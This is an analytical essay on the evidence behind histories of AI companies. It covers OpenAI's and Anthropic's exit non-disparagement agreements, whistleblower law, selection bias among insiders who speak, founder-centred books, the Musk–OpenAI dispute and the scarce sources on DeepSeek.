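*The Scaling Era* (2025), by Patel and Gavin Leech, is presented as an oral history of AI. It collects passages from Patel's podcast interviews with company heads, researchers and others, arranged by subject with explanatory notes. It is a good source for what people building AI believed at the time, including how quickly models would improve and what might go wrong.

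These interviews are valuable because the speakers didn't yet know how things would turn out, unlike John Dean when he testified about Nixon. When a researcher tells Patel in 2023 what he expects by 2026, nobody has to rely on his memory of that prediction. An hour of conversation also gives him time to explain his assumptions, so readers can see which ones later failed.

The name "oral history" is a little generous, however. Oral historians usually ask people about events they lived through, often when the speakers no longer have a job to protect. Many of Patel's guests were still running the companies or working in them, and they talked largely about the future. Arranging the answers by subject also separates them from the surrounding questions. Readers may misunderstand a sentence about safety rules if they don't know which version of the rules the speaker had in mind.

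A tougher interviewer doesn't necessarily get better evidence than the hosts of such podcasts, who are often criticized as too friendly because they need future guests. On 60 Minutes, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman to make these decisions. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one." The question was good and the answer disarming, but viewers learned nothing about any decision he had made.

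Patel's defenders can reasonably say that an interviewer's knowledge of the subject matters more than hostility. An executive can recite a prepared line to a host who doesn't understand how companies train models, but this is harder with a host who asks why the line is true. Guests who feel at ease may also say more than they planned. Fortune called Amodei's July 2025 conversation with the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz "candid and emotionally charged", and said he had rarely been so open.

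An executive can still be candid about beliefs without disclosing what the company did, and an interview that covers many subjects makes that disclosure easier to avoid. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman about hiring hardware people, whether GPT-6 would write great poetry and how he would revive St. Louis. Those questions suit a general audience, but they leave less time to follow up on answers about safety.

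More preparation by interviewers would have helped with Anthropic. The footnote about lowering safeguards was public from October 2024, so any host could have read it to Amodei and asked how close a competitor would have to come before he used it. His answer would have been more useful than another explanation of the if-then rule.

Public documents were not enough to check OpenAI's conduct. An interviewer in early 2024 could have asked Altman what share of the company's chips the Superalignment team had used in the previous quarter, but could not have checked his answer. The people who could have supplied the figure told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or shares if he named them.

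## Who is free to write: OpenAI's exit agreements and the people who speak

Kahn's sources had good reason to worry about their shares. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Anyone who signed also had to keep the agreement secret, so outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for contentment.

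### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, a stake in the company. Equity vests on a schedule, and employees normally regard vested equity as theirs. Because OpenAI was a private company, staff couldn't sell their equity on a stock exchange. They had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company lets staff sell to chosen buyers.

The journalist Kelsey Piper exposed the exit agreements in two articles for Vox (2024). The documents she obtained show how they worked.

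1. A departing employee received a separation letter. To keep any vested equity, the employee had to sign a release of claims, a promise not to sue, within 60 days.
2. The release also contained a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Anyone who broke it would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer. In return OpenAI offered only the equity that the employee had already earned.
3. A further clause made the agreement itself secret. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced the same day, Piper wrote that even acknowledging its existence was a violation.
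4. Some employees had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer.
5. One man declined to sign and hired a lawyer anyway. OpenAI stopped telling him that it could cancel his equity and told him instead that he would be shut out of future tender offers.

The last threat was nearly as serious as cancellation, because equity is of little use to someone who can't sell it. It also let Altman truthfully say that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

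People disagreed about how much the agreement forbade. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, at first interpreted one clause as a ban on anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Jacob Hilton, the former OpenAI researcher, argued that the clause was meant only to stop people stealing its business relationships. In the comments, a METR researcher who had signed the release wrote that a strict reading had seemed absurd at the time, and that lawyers had since said the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. Even so, an employee could be certain only by speaking and seeing whether OpenAI sued.

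### What the executives knew

Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about what OpenAI had offered him because he had refused to sign. After Piper's first article appeared on 17 May 2024, OpenAI told her that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources thought this was a new policy. When she asked, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality."

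Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that it was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Four days later, Piper published the documents. Jason Kwon had signed the separation letter, and Brad Lightcap had signed the release. On 10 April 2023, Altman himself had signed the incorporation papers of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, and those papers contained the 60-day rule.

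Gizmodo wrote that the documents suggested Altman did know. They prove that he signed them, but chief executives do sign long legal papers without reading them. His denial could be true, though it would mean he hadn't read the rules governing most of his employees' pay. It is easier to show that Kwon knew. In a leaked message, he told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier, so by his own account somebody at OpenAI knew of the problem for weeks before the public did.

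### The release of former staff

OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, the company told them that it would not cancel their equity or enforce the non-disparagement terms. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly says that the release covers "a majority" of past employees. The exception may matter out of proportion to the number of people it covers, because senior people are more likely to have had the bargaining power to get a mutual promise, and they are also the people who saw safety decisions being made.

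Outsiders had trouble telling who was free to criticize OpenAI. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements and found only five who had publicly reported their release. But the low count is poor evidence that OpenAI left the rest bound. One former employee explained in the comments that the company's e-mail lifted the ban on criticism but not the secrecy requirement, so they had asked permission before mentioning their release. Others may not have seen a reason to post.

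### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. After former employees and others raised the issue on LessWrong in the summer of 2024, McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had by default included them in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It had never tied them to vested equity. He first said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. When challenged, he wrote, "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He added that everyone was now free to say they had signed one.

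At least one contract was more explicit than "unclear" suggests. Nanda, a researcher who left Anthropic in mid-2022 after six months, published the clauses he had signed, which required both sides to keep the "terms and existence" of the agreement confidential. His treatment was otherwise much better than what Piper found at OpenAI. He had no equity that Anthropic could threaten to take away, he received a cash payment, and the company paid for his lawyer. The contract also let him report crimes and make disclosures protected by British employment law.

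Anthropic released Nanda when he asked, and he had little to reveal. His main criticism was that the company was too willing to push AI capabilities forward, but he was broadly a fan and would consider going back. An outsider who knew only that he was under a secret contract would probably have guessed that he had something worse to say. He is only one person, and the possibility of returning gave him a reason to be polite, but his case is a reason not to assume that everyone who stays silent is hiding a complaint.

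### What still restrains people

The METR researcher thought confidentiality agreements restrained people more than the ban on criticism did, because they cover almost anything an employee learns at work. A non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only when the criticism rests on public information. The researcher also noted that a company can retaliate without legal action, for example by losing interest in a joint project or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Some people also hold back because they want to be seen as neutral experts.

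Shares can still affect what former employees say after a company promises not to confiscate them. The incorporation papers gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change, but this reassurance wasn't a contractual commitment. A stake can also discourage criticism without any threat from the company, because a scandal would lower the stake's value. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified.

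A job at a competitor, by contrast, can encourage former employees to criticise OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had directly lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices towards departing employees. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov had since joined Anthropic. His new job gave him more freedom to criticise OpenAI and also an interest in doing so.

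### A memoir restrained after publication

Sarah Wynn-Williams joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2011 and was director of global public policy when the company fired her in 2017. Her memoir, *Careless People* (2025), is about the company's politics and its executives' behaviour, not AI safety, but it is the clearest example of how a non-disparagement clause can affect an author after publication.

Wynn-Williams had signed the clause as part of her severance agreement. Meta says she accepted a $780,000 payout (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). She says she had to sign before she could claim back more than $300,000 in business expenses. The agreement sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

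Meta went to an emergency arbitrator in the week Wynn-Williams's book was published. On 12 March 2025 he ordered her to stop promoting it, ruling that the company would otherwise suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" (Insurance Journal, 2025). Wynn-Williams took no part in the proceedings. According to PPC Land, her later complaint alleges that Meta had sent its notice to an e-mail address she hadn't used in years.

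The publisher was not a party to her contract and kept selling the book. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), it pointed out that the order did not refer to the book's claims. The arbitrator had enforced a promise not to criticise, which even true criticism would break. Engadget's *Meta is trying to stop a former employee from promoting her book* reports that Meta's spokesman nevertheless said the ruling "affirms" that a "false and defamatory book" should never have been published.

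The order made it harder for readers to test Wynn-Williams's account, and did less damage to the text itself. Several former colleagues publicly disputed the account, and Meta said she had avoided the usual fact-checking. An author would normally answer in interviews, produce a document or admit a mistake, but she could do none of this safely because Meta was seeking $50,000 for each violation. At the Hay Festival in 2026, she sat on stage while two other people discussed her situation. Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’* reports that she did not even nod, on her lawyer's advice.

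She sued in June 2026 to have the order lifted and the severance agreement set aside. Meta replied that she was using the courts "to sell books" (Fortune, 2026). *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled against her challenge in September because she had waited too long, having taken part in the arbitration for over a year. That ruling also did not decide whether the book was accurate.

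*Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes an essay in which Wynn-Williams described rehearsing sentences and then stopping before she said them. *Careless People* still became a bestseller, so Meta did not suppress it. The case may have more effect on people who are still deciding whether to write, but nobody can count how many of them abandon their books.

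### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives some AI employees a right to report danger, and no contract can remove that right. It protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company who has authority over them or power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep those who use it informed.

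Under these rules, skipping the review for the GPT-4 test in India probably wouldn't have counted as a catastrophic danger, since Campbell, who testified about the test, did not think the model presented a huge risk. But large developers must now publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework required the review, skipping it could break the law, and a safety employee who reported it to the attorney general would be protected.

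SB 53 does not protect people who disclose information to journalists, authors (including biographers) or the public. It also leaves out contractors and most employees who don't work on safety risks. An engineer outside that work who saw a disturbing test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly covers reports of illegal conduct, and much of what people call reckless in AI development is legal.

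Congress had passed no equivalent by the time SB 53 took effect. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and bar companies from using contracts or arbitration clauses to make people give up their rights. It would protect reports to regulators, Congress and people within the company. So even this broader bill would do little for a memoirist in Wynn-Williams's position, unless she had also taken her story to the authorities.

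### Who has spoken

The best-known collective statement is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024. Its 13 signatories were four current and seven former OpenAI employees, one former Google DeepMind employee, and Nanda, who still worked at DeepMind and disclosed his own secret agreement with Anthropic weeks later. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, create anonymous channels for reporting risks, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed.

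OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees at the time, so four signatories were less than 0.4 per cent of the staff. The seven former employees were about 1 per cent of the 500 or more people who might have signed exit agreements. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the letter came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying news report was about the test in India. Platformer suggested that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little.

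Some later statements came from the same people. At least four of the twelve who filed the brief in April 2025, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, had signed the letter. Campbell was also one of the twelve. Nolan (2025) describes *The OpenAI Files*, which two watchdog groups compiled from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. Such a collection helps researchers find evidence but adds few new witnesses.

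Resignation statements tend to contain little about specific decisions. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, announced his departure in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example. Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, did criticise a specific decision, the one to put advertisements in ChatGPT. These people are reliable sources on their own alarm, but a reader can't learn from Adler's or Sharma's statement which model, if any, their employer should have held back.

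Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's programming tool Codex, gave a much more favourable account in *Reflections on OpenAI*, which he published in July 2025, weeks after leaving. He wrote that more people worked on safety than online critics suggested. He said they focused more on practical problems such as hate speech, bioweapons and self-harm than on AI seeking power, and that OpenAI published too little of their work.

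His account is recent and specific, and his criticism of the secrecy makes him more believable. But he was describing what he saw from a product team, so his essay is weak evidence about executives' arguments over whether to release a model. He also reported that the company had grown from just over 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in his year there, which put him in the top 30 per cent by length of service. Most of his colleagues in mid-2025 therefore hadn't been at OpenAI when the directors fired Altman in 2023, and readers would have learned little about that year from even a fair poll of them.

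### How selection changes the picture

Differences in who chooses to speak can mislead readers even if every speaker is honest. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are dissatisfied with its safety practice. An author invites every employee to talk. The dissatisfied are keener, so 15 per cent of them agree, compared with only 3 per cent of the others. Then the company introduces contracts that make most of the dissatisfied too afraid to talk.

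| | Without the contracts | With the contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied employees who talk | 30 of 200 (15%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Other employees who talk | 24 of 800 (3%) | 24 of 800 (3%) |
| Dissatisfied share of those who talk | 30 of 54 (56%) | 4 of 28 (14%) |
| True share in the company | 20% | 20% |

The first author would report that most insiders are worried, while the second, describing the same company, would report that complaints come from a small minority.

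The size of the error depends on the ratio between dissatisfied people's likelihood of talking and everyone else's. Multiplying the true odds that a person is dissatisfied by this ratio gives the odds among those who talk. The true odds here are 1 to 4. Without the contracts, dissatisfied people are five times as likely to talk as others, so the odds among speakers are 5 to 4. With the contracts, they are two-thirds as likely, so the odds are 1 to 6. If the contracts silenced both groups in the same proportion, the author would have fewer interviews but the same percentage of dissatisfied speakers. A reader of a real book would need the ratio to work out the true share, and nobody knows it for any AI company.

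More interviews do not correct this bias. An author who doubled the number of speakers at the same ratio would be more confident in the same wrong percentage. The speakers do provide a minimum. If 30 people on a staff of 1,000 say they are dissatisfied, at least 3 per cent of the staff are.

Claims that a particular event happened hold up far better, because an e-mail proving that a manager skipped a test remains proof no matter who is free to speak. But exit agreements can keep the e-mail from coming out. Suppose ten dissatisfied employees know about the skipped test and each decides independently whether to talk. If each has a 15 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one does is 80 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰). If a contract lowers each person's chance to 2 per cent, the chance that anyone talks falls to 18 per cent. Contracts therefore do most to hide events that few people witnessed,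 which may include a chief executive's decision to overrule a safety team.

### Whether people who leave are better witnesses

The people who speak are not a random sample, and some readers think that is an advantage. They reason that a safety researcher who quits knows more about safety than many colleagues in sales combined, and that someone who risks a lot of money to speak is probably sincere. Kokotajlo fits this view well, since he was prepared to lose equity that The New York Times valued at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

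The argument about sincerity is strong. When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he didn't know that OpenAI would later promise to let everyone keep their shares, so it hardly matters that he didn't lose his in the end. But a sincere account can still be inaccurate. Wynn-Williams has suffered heavily for her book, and her former colleagues may still be right about some of the episodes they dispute. Speaking can also bring rewards, including book sales and the goodwill of a new employer.

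The argument about knowledge is right only for some claims. Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, so he knew firsthand that it was struggling to get computing power. Kokotajlo knew only secondhand about the missed review in India. Expertise in AI risk helps a witness judge whether a missed review mattered, but it does not give the witness firsthand knowledge of what happened.

In May 2024, OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement clauses, which offers a partial test of how much those clauses had kept people from speaking. If they had been the main obstacle, specific allegations should have followed quickly. The Right to Warn letter appeared within two weeks, but it gave little detail. Perhaps most former employees had no serious complaint, just as Nanda had none about Anthropic. Or perhaps confidentiality was the bigger obstacle, as the METR researcher thought.

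The 2026 trial suggests that confidentiality, rather than having nothing to say, kept at least some executives quiet. Murati had said little in public about GPT-4 Turbo, but when questioned under oath, she described what Altman had told her and what she did about it. The evidence is imperfect because Musk's lawyers chose witnesses who could hurt Altman. Nobody called a large group of ordinary employees, so the trial doesn't show whether they also had more to say.

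### Asking the staff directly

A good survey would include people who never write a post or call a reporter. The closest thing to a full count of staff opinion at OpenAI is the letter that nearly all employees signed in November 2023 to demand Altman's return. The letter was a poor measure of what they privately thought, because colleagues could see who had signed and everyone's shares were at risk if the company collapsed.

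Anthropic's *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, drew on a wider group than most journalism does. Its researchers surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 employees. The questions covered how employees used Claude and how much it helped them, not how the company decided what was safe to release. The answers were not anonymous, and people who liked using Claude may have been more likely to reply. The Slack polls at Anthropic that METR later examined were also about speed of work.

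Nobody seems to have published a comparable survey about release decisions. A useful one would have to draw names at random from lists of current and former staff, let an outside organisation collect the answers anonymously, and report how many people refused. It would ask employees at several companies whether, in the past year, they had personally seen a model released before a required test was finished. Asking whether they trust their leaders would mostly measure mood. The companies would have to supply the lists and waive confidentiality for the answers.

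## Who is written about: founders, OpenAI and the companies with no biographer

Books about AI companies usually follow a founder, so they seldom reach the safety reviewers, company lawyers and middle managers whom a random survey would include. More of their authors have written about OpenAI than about any of its competitors.

### Eleven books

The table below lists eleven English-language books published between 2021 and October 2026. It includes the books used in the earlier cases, other well-known books about the same companies, and one found in a search for books on Anthropic. No similar search covered xAI, Meta's AI work or Chinese companies, so their absence from the table doesn't mean there are no books about them.

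Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), the earliest of these books, follows researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton through several companies. Walter Isaacson's *Elon Musk* (2023) covers the founding of OpenAI and xAI. Rivlin's *AI Valley* (2025) tells much of its story through the investor Reid Hoffman. According to the bookseller Porchlight Books (2026), Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* came out on 6 October 2026 and draws on more than 150 interviews. The NetGalley blurb for *Dario Amodei* describes the book as "part biography, part intellectual thriller, part warning" and as a story about a brother and sister, although Anthropic had seven founders.

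| Book | Year | Companies | Central figures | Did they cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metz, *Genius Makers* | 2021 | Google, Facebook and others | Hinton and other researchers | Gave interviews |
| Isaacson, *Elon Musk* | 2023 | Musk's companies, early OpenAI | Musk | Yes, with very close access |
| Suleyman, *The Coming Wave* | 2023 | DeepMind, as an example | The author | His own book |
| Olson, *Supremacy* | 2024 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Altman, Hassabis | Partly; Legg was a source |
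| Rivlin, *AI Valley* | 2025 | Several | Hoffman | Apparently |
| Hagey, *The Optimist* | 2025 | OpenAI | Altman | Yes |
| Hao, *Empire of AI* | 2025 | OpenAI | Altman, and people the industry affects | No |
| Patel and Leech, *The Scaling Era* | 2025 | Several | Founders and researchers | Gave interviews |
| *Dario Amodei* | 2026 | Anthropic | Dario and Daniela Amodei | Unclear |
| Mallaby, *The Infinity Machine* | 2026 | DeepMind | Hassabis | Yes |
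| Roose, *The AGI Chronicles* | 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Several | Many interviews |

Seven of the eleven works have founders as their main subject or author. None centres on a safety reviewer, a lawyer or a middle manager. Two of the four that concentrate on one AI company are about OpenAI, and most of the other works also cover it. *The Scaling Era* includes interviews with researchers, but its publicity names five people, all of whom founded or co-founded an organisation.

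There are practical reasons why books focus on founders. A founder can give an author access to the company, while a safety reviewer usually needs permission to talk. Publishers also know that a famous name sells books. Committees are also hard to write about. Isaacson told GeekWire that he wanted his book to consist of "bite-sized stories", and a long review meeting rarely fits that form.

Magazine profiles also focus on one person. Big Technology, a newsletter that interviewed Amodei for a long profile, reports that some people see him as a safety-minded leader and others as a controlling "doomer". Yet Fortune reported in October 2026 that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes, worth about $200 billion altogether. That is a reason to ask what the other six decided, though equal stakes don't prove equal authority.

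### Isaacson on Musk and OpenAI

Isaacson got unusually good terms from Musk. He asked to watch Musk at work more closely than any biographer had watched anyone, and told him that Musk would have no control over the book and would not see it in advance. Isaacson recalled on an Apple News podcast that Musk's reply, "Sure. Let's go," surprised him.

The book gives Musk's view of how OpenAI began. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract adapted for Time magazine, traces Musk's fear of AI to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis. Musk then argued about it with Google's Larry Page, who thought machines surpassing humans would simply be the next stage of evolution. When Google moved to buy DeepMind at the end of 2013, Musk tried to raise money to stop the sale. He failed, and later agreed with Altman at a dinner in Palo Alto to found a nonprofit lab that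 would publish its software.

In this account, Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018 because he was determined to develop AI at his own companies. He tried to persuade Altman to merge OpenAI into Tesla, but the OpenAI team refused. Altman then started a for-profit arm. In February 2023 Musk summoned Altman and demanded to know how a nonprofit built on donations could legally become a business.

Isaacson's access to Musk produced a useful detail about DeepMind. Olson said that the ethics board Google had promised never happened. Isaacson writes that Page agreed to a "safety council" with Musk as a member, and that it met once, at SpaceX, with Page and Hassabis present. If this was the same body, Olson was nearly right. But Isaacson reports only that Musk thought the council was worthless, not what anyone proposed at the meeting or whether the council could have stopped Google from doing anything.

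Sources disagree about when Musk quarrelled with Page. Isaacson puts the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013, while Rivlin puts it in the summer of 2015. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) also implies 2015, and reports that Musk called Page's insult "the last straw". They may have quarrelled twice. A quarrel in 2013 would help explain why Musk tried to keep DeepMind from Google, whereas one in 2015 would make the founding of OpenAI later that year look more like a reaction to an insult.

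### The e-mails and the diary

During Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI published an e-mail that Musk had sent Altman on 20 November 2015, before the lab launched. He wrote that the planned structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

Isaacson's extract describes Musk objecting to OpenAI's for-profit arm in 2023 but doesn't mention that Musk himself had once suggested, in an e-mail, an ordinary company alongside a nonprofit. The e-mail is strong evidence of what he thought that day, but weaker evidence of what he wanted later, because OpenAI chose which messages to publish while he was suing it.

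Greg Brockman's diary gives a co-founder's side of Musk's break with OpenAI. In a September 2017 entry, according to Fortune (2026), he asked how to make $1 billion and wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He thought that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". Isaacson writes that Musk left because he wanted to build AI elsewhere, but the diary shows that at least one co-founder was also trying to get away from him.

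Altman testified that control was the sticking point. According to Bloomberg Government, he said Musk wanted control only in the early days but would not commit to that in a contract. He also said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant, and this account helped his case. Rivlin reports another problem, writing that Altman telephoned Hoffman in a panic in 2018 because Musk was unhappy and OpenAI's people "had no idea how" to achieve what they wanted.

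Isaacson was right about Tesla, though. Brockman testified that Musk, while leaving OpenAI in February 2018, told about 40 employees that he saw a merger with Tesla as the only viable path. Brockman opposed Musk in the lawsuit, so his testimony is strong evidence for this part of the story.

The diary is harder to interpret on the question the lawsuit was about. On 6 November 2017 Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman wrote afterwards that if they were "doing b-corp" (setting up a kind of for-profit company) three months later, "then it was a lie". In another entry he wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him". ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that reproduced part of the judge's January order, reports that she thought the entries could be read in several ways, one of which would support Musk's claim of fraud. The court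 dismissed the case without deciding which reading was correct.

Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. A person can assure someone that they intend to do something without promising that they will always intend it. The November diary entry suggests Brockman knew that this distinction might not comfort Musk much.

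The order of the entries matters too. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, writes that Brockman asked himself that question days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. By Fortune's dates, he asked it about two months before the November meeting. Both could be right if he had also given Musk an earlier assurance. But in Atkins's version he seems to have misled Musk and then considered how to make $1 billion, while in Fortune's he was weighing his options before he gave the assurance that he worried might become a lie.

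### The Starlink correction

Isaacson's best-known mistake is about Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Ukraine relied on it after Russia's invasion in 2022 and tried to use it to guide sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea. Isaacson wrote that Musk decided on the night of the attack not to allow this. The Washington Post printed the passage as an extract in September 2023.

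Isaacson soon withdrew the claim. In posts quoted in a CNN report carried by KTVZ, he said he had mistakenly concluded from his conversations with Musk that the policy dated from that night. "He now says that the policy had been implemented earlier," Isaacson wrote, and that Musk had only reaffirmed it when the Ukrainians asked for coverage. According to the Post's correction, reproduced by KRDO, Musk had already disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. The publisher promised to correct future editions, and Fortune (2023) called the episode embarrassing for any author.

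Isaacson's access to Musk didn't prevent the error and may have encouraged it. He could ask Musk about anything, which made it easier to rely on Musk for a fact that Starlink's engineers or the Ukrainians could have checked. The ban on advance reading protected Isaacson's independence, but it also meant that Musk couldn't catch the mistake before publication. Mallaby let Hassabis read and comment on his book, which carries its own risk but would probably have caught Isaacson's mistake.

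The mistaken version was also the better story, because one man's decision during a battle is more dramatic than a rule already in force. The correction still depends on Musk, who had been heavily criticized over the first version. Starlink's records of when it switched off coverage would be better evidence than either of his accounts.

### DeepSeek and two interviews

DeepSeek has given outsiders nothing like the access Isaacson had. The company, based in Hangzhou, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund founded by Liang Wenfeng, and became world-famous in January 2025, when its cheap AI models set off a fall in technology shares. By then Liang had given two interviews, in 2023 and 2024, both to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that he had given no others, as did Reuters in a story carried by Fidelity as *DeepSeek founder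 Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. DeepSeek didn't answer Reuters' request for an interview.

Profiles published that month therefore relied on the same two conversations. CGTN used translated extracts from them. Fortune (2025) quoted the second and added a former associate's recollection, taken from the Financial Times, of a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle". The outlet that published the conversations also appears in English as DarkWaves and Anyong, so a reader could mistake it for three separate sources.

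The same reporter, Lily Yu, wrote up both interviews. Yu's questions in the first, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), were mostly about money, chips and hiring. Liang said High-Flyer had no written corporate culture, and that how a manager made decisions when a problem came up became the guideline for everyone else. If DeepSeek works the same way, it may have few documents like the ones that revealed OpenAI's quarrels.

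ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* contains a translation of the second interview. In it, Liang called the company "entirely bottom-up" and said that anyone on the team could use its chips without approval, though managers directed resources to ideas that showed promise. He said there was no agreed roadmap to AGI even inside the company.

Yu didn't ask about safety in either interview. Readers can't learn from the interviews who decides that a model is ready, whether anyone tests it for dangerous abilities first, or whether a worried researcher could delay it. ChinaTalk observes that DeepSeek's mission statement doesn't mention safety either. But a company can test its models without mentioning safety in its mission statement, and OpenAI's case shows that the reverse can also happen.

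Readers can at least check the interviews against each other. In 2023 Liang said he was talking to possible funders and that venture capitalists were hard to win over because they wanted products quickly. A year later he said, "Money has never been the problem for us." He may have stopped needing investors in between, or preferred to forget that they had hesitated. Someone who read only the second interview would think he had never looked for investors.

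### The leaked investor meeting

In May 2026 Liang spoke to investors for almost four hours while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time. Two months later the Chinese publication elsewhere printed 52 of his remarks in *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), with a warning that some of the wording might differ from the original. According to Momentum Works, a PDF that claimed to be the full transcript soon spread online.

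The best evidence that the transcript is real is a report in China's National Business Daily, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026). Institutions that had invested in DeepSeek told the newspaper that the transcript was genuine, but DeepSeek didn't reply to its questions. Reuters' *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* relied on another Chinese outlet, Yicai, which relied on a transcript, so it isn't independent confirmation.

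Liang was speaking to investors rather than the public, which makes the transcript more revealing than a third interview would have been, but he was also asking them for money. The investors who vouched for the transcript had their own interest in the company's reputation. HK01's *DeepSeek不做｢更賺錢｣的公司 梁文峰四小時投資人會議講了甚麼？* reports speculation in China that the transcript spread so fast because investors wanted to promote a second funding round, which valued DeepSeek 37 per cent higher than the first.

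The leak can be used to check an outside estimate. HK01 reports that Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at about 20,000 H100 equivalents, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. (The H100 is a powerful Nvidia Hopper chip.) In 2024 ChinaTalk had reported an analyst's guess of more than 50,000 Hopper chips. The figures may conflict less than they seem to, since Nvidia also made weaker Hopper chips for China. Liang also had a reason to give a low number, because American export rules restrict what DeepSeek can buy. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, he told the investors that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". That statement is easier to believe than his total because it was awkward to admit.

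The transcript's main addition on safety is an ambition of Liang's. Li and Wen report that he expects models first to learn continuously and then to develop their own successors. Anthropic's policy calls for special precautions for models that greatly speed up AI research. ChinaTalk writes that no one at the meeting, including the investors, brought up the dangers of AGI.

DeepSeek lets outsiders download and test its models, which OpenAI doesn't allow with its most advanced ones. Those tests can reveal dangerous behaviour that no memoir would mention, but not whether anyone at DeepSeek knew about it before the release.

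### How the imbalance misleads readers

Lessons about boards from OpenAI may be useless at DeepSeek or DeepMind, though readers who know OpenAI best are likely to assume that other AI companies work in much the same way. OpenAI's directors could fire Altman because a nonprofit board had power over a chief executive who owned no shares. Liang supplied 40 per cent of DeepSeek's first outside funding round himself, according to Momentum Works, and it is hard to imagine directors removing him in the same way. At DeepMind, the founders' main opponents were executives of their parent company.

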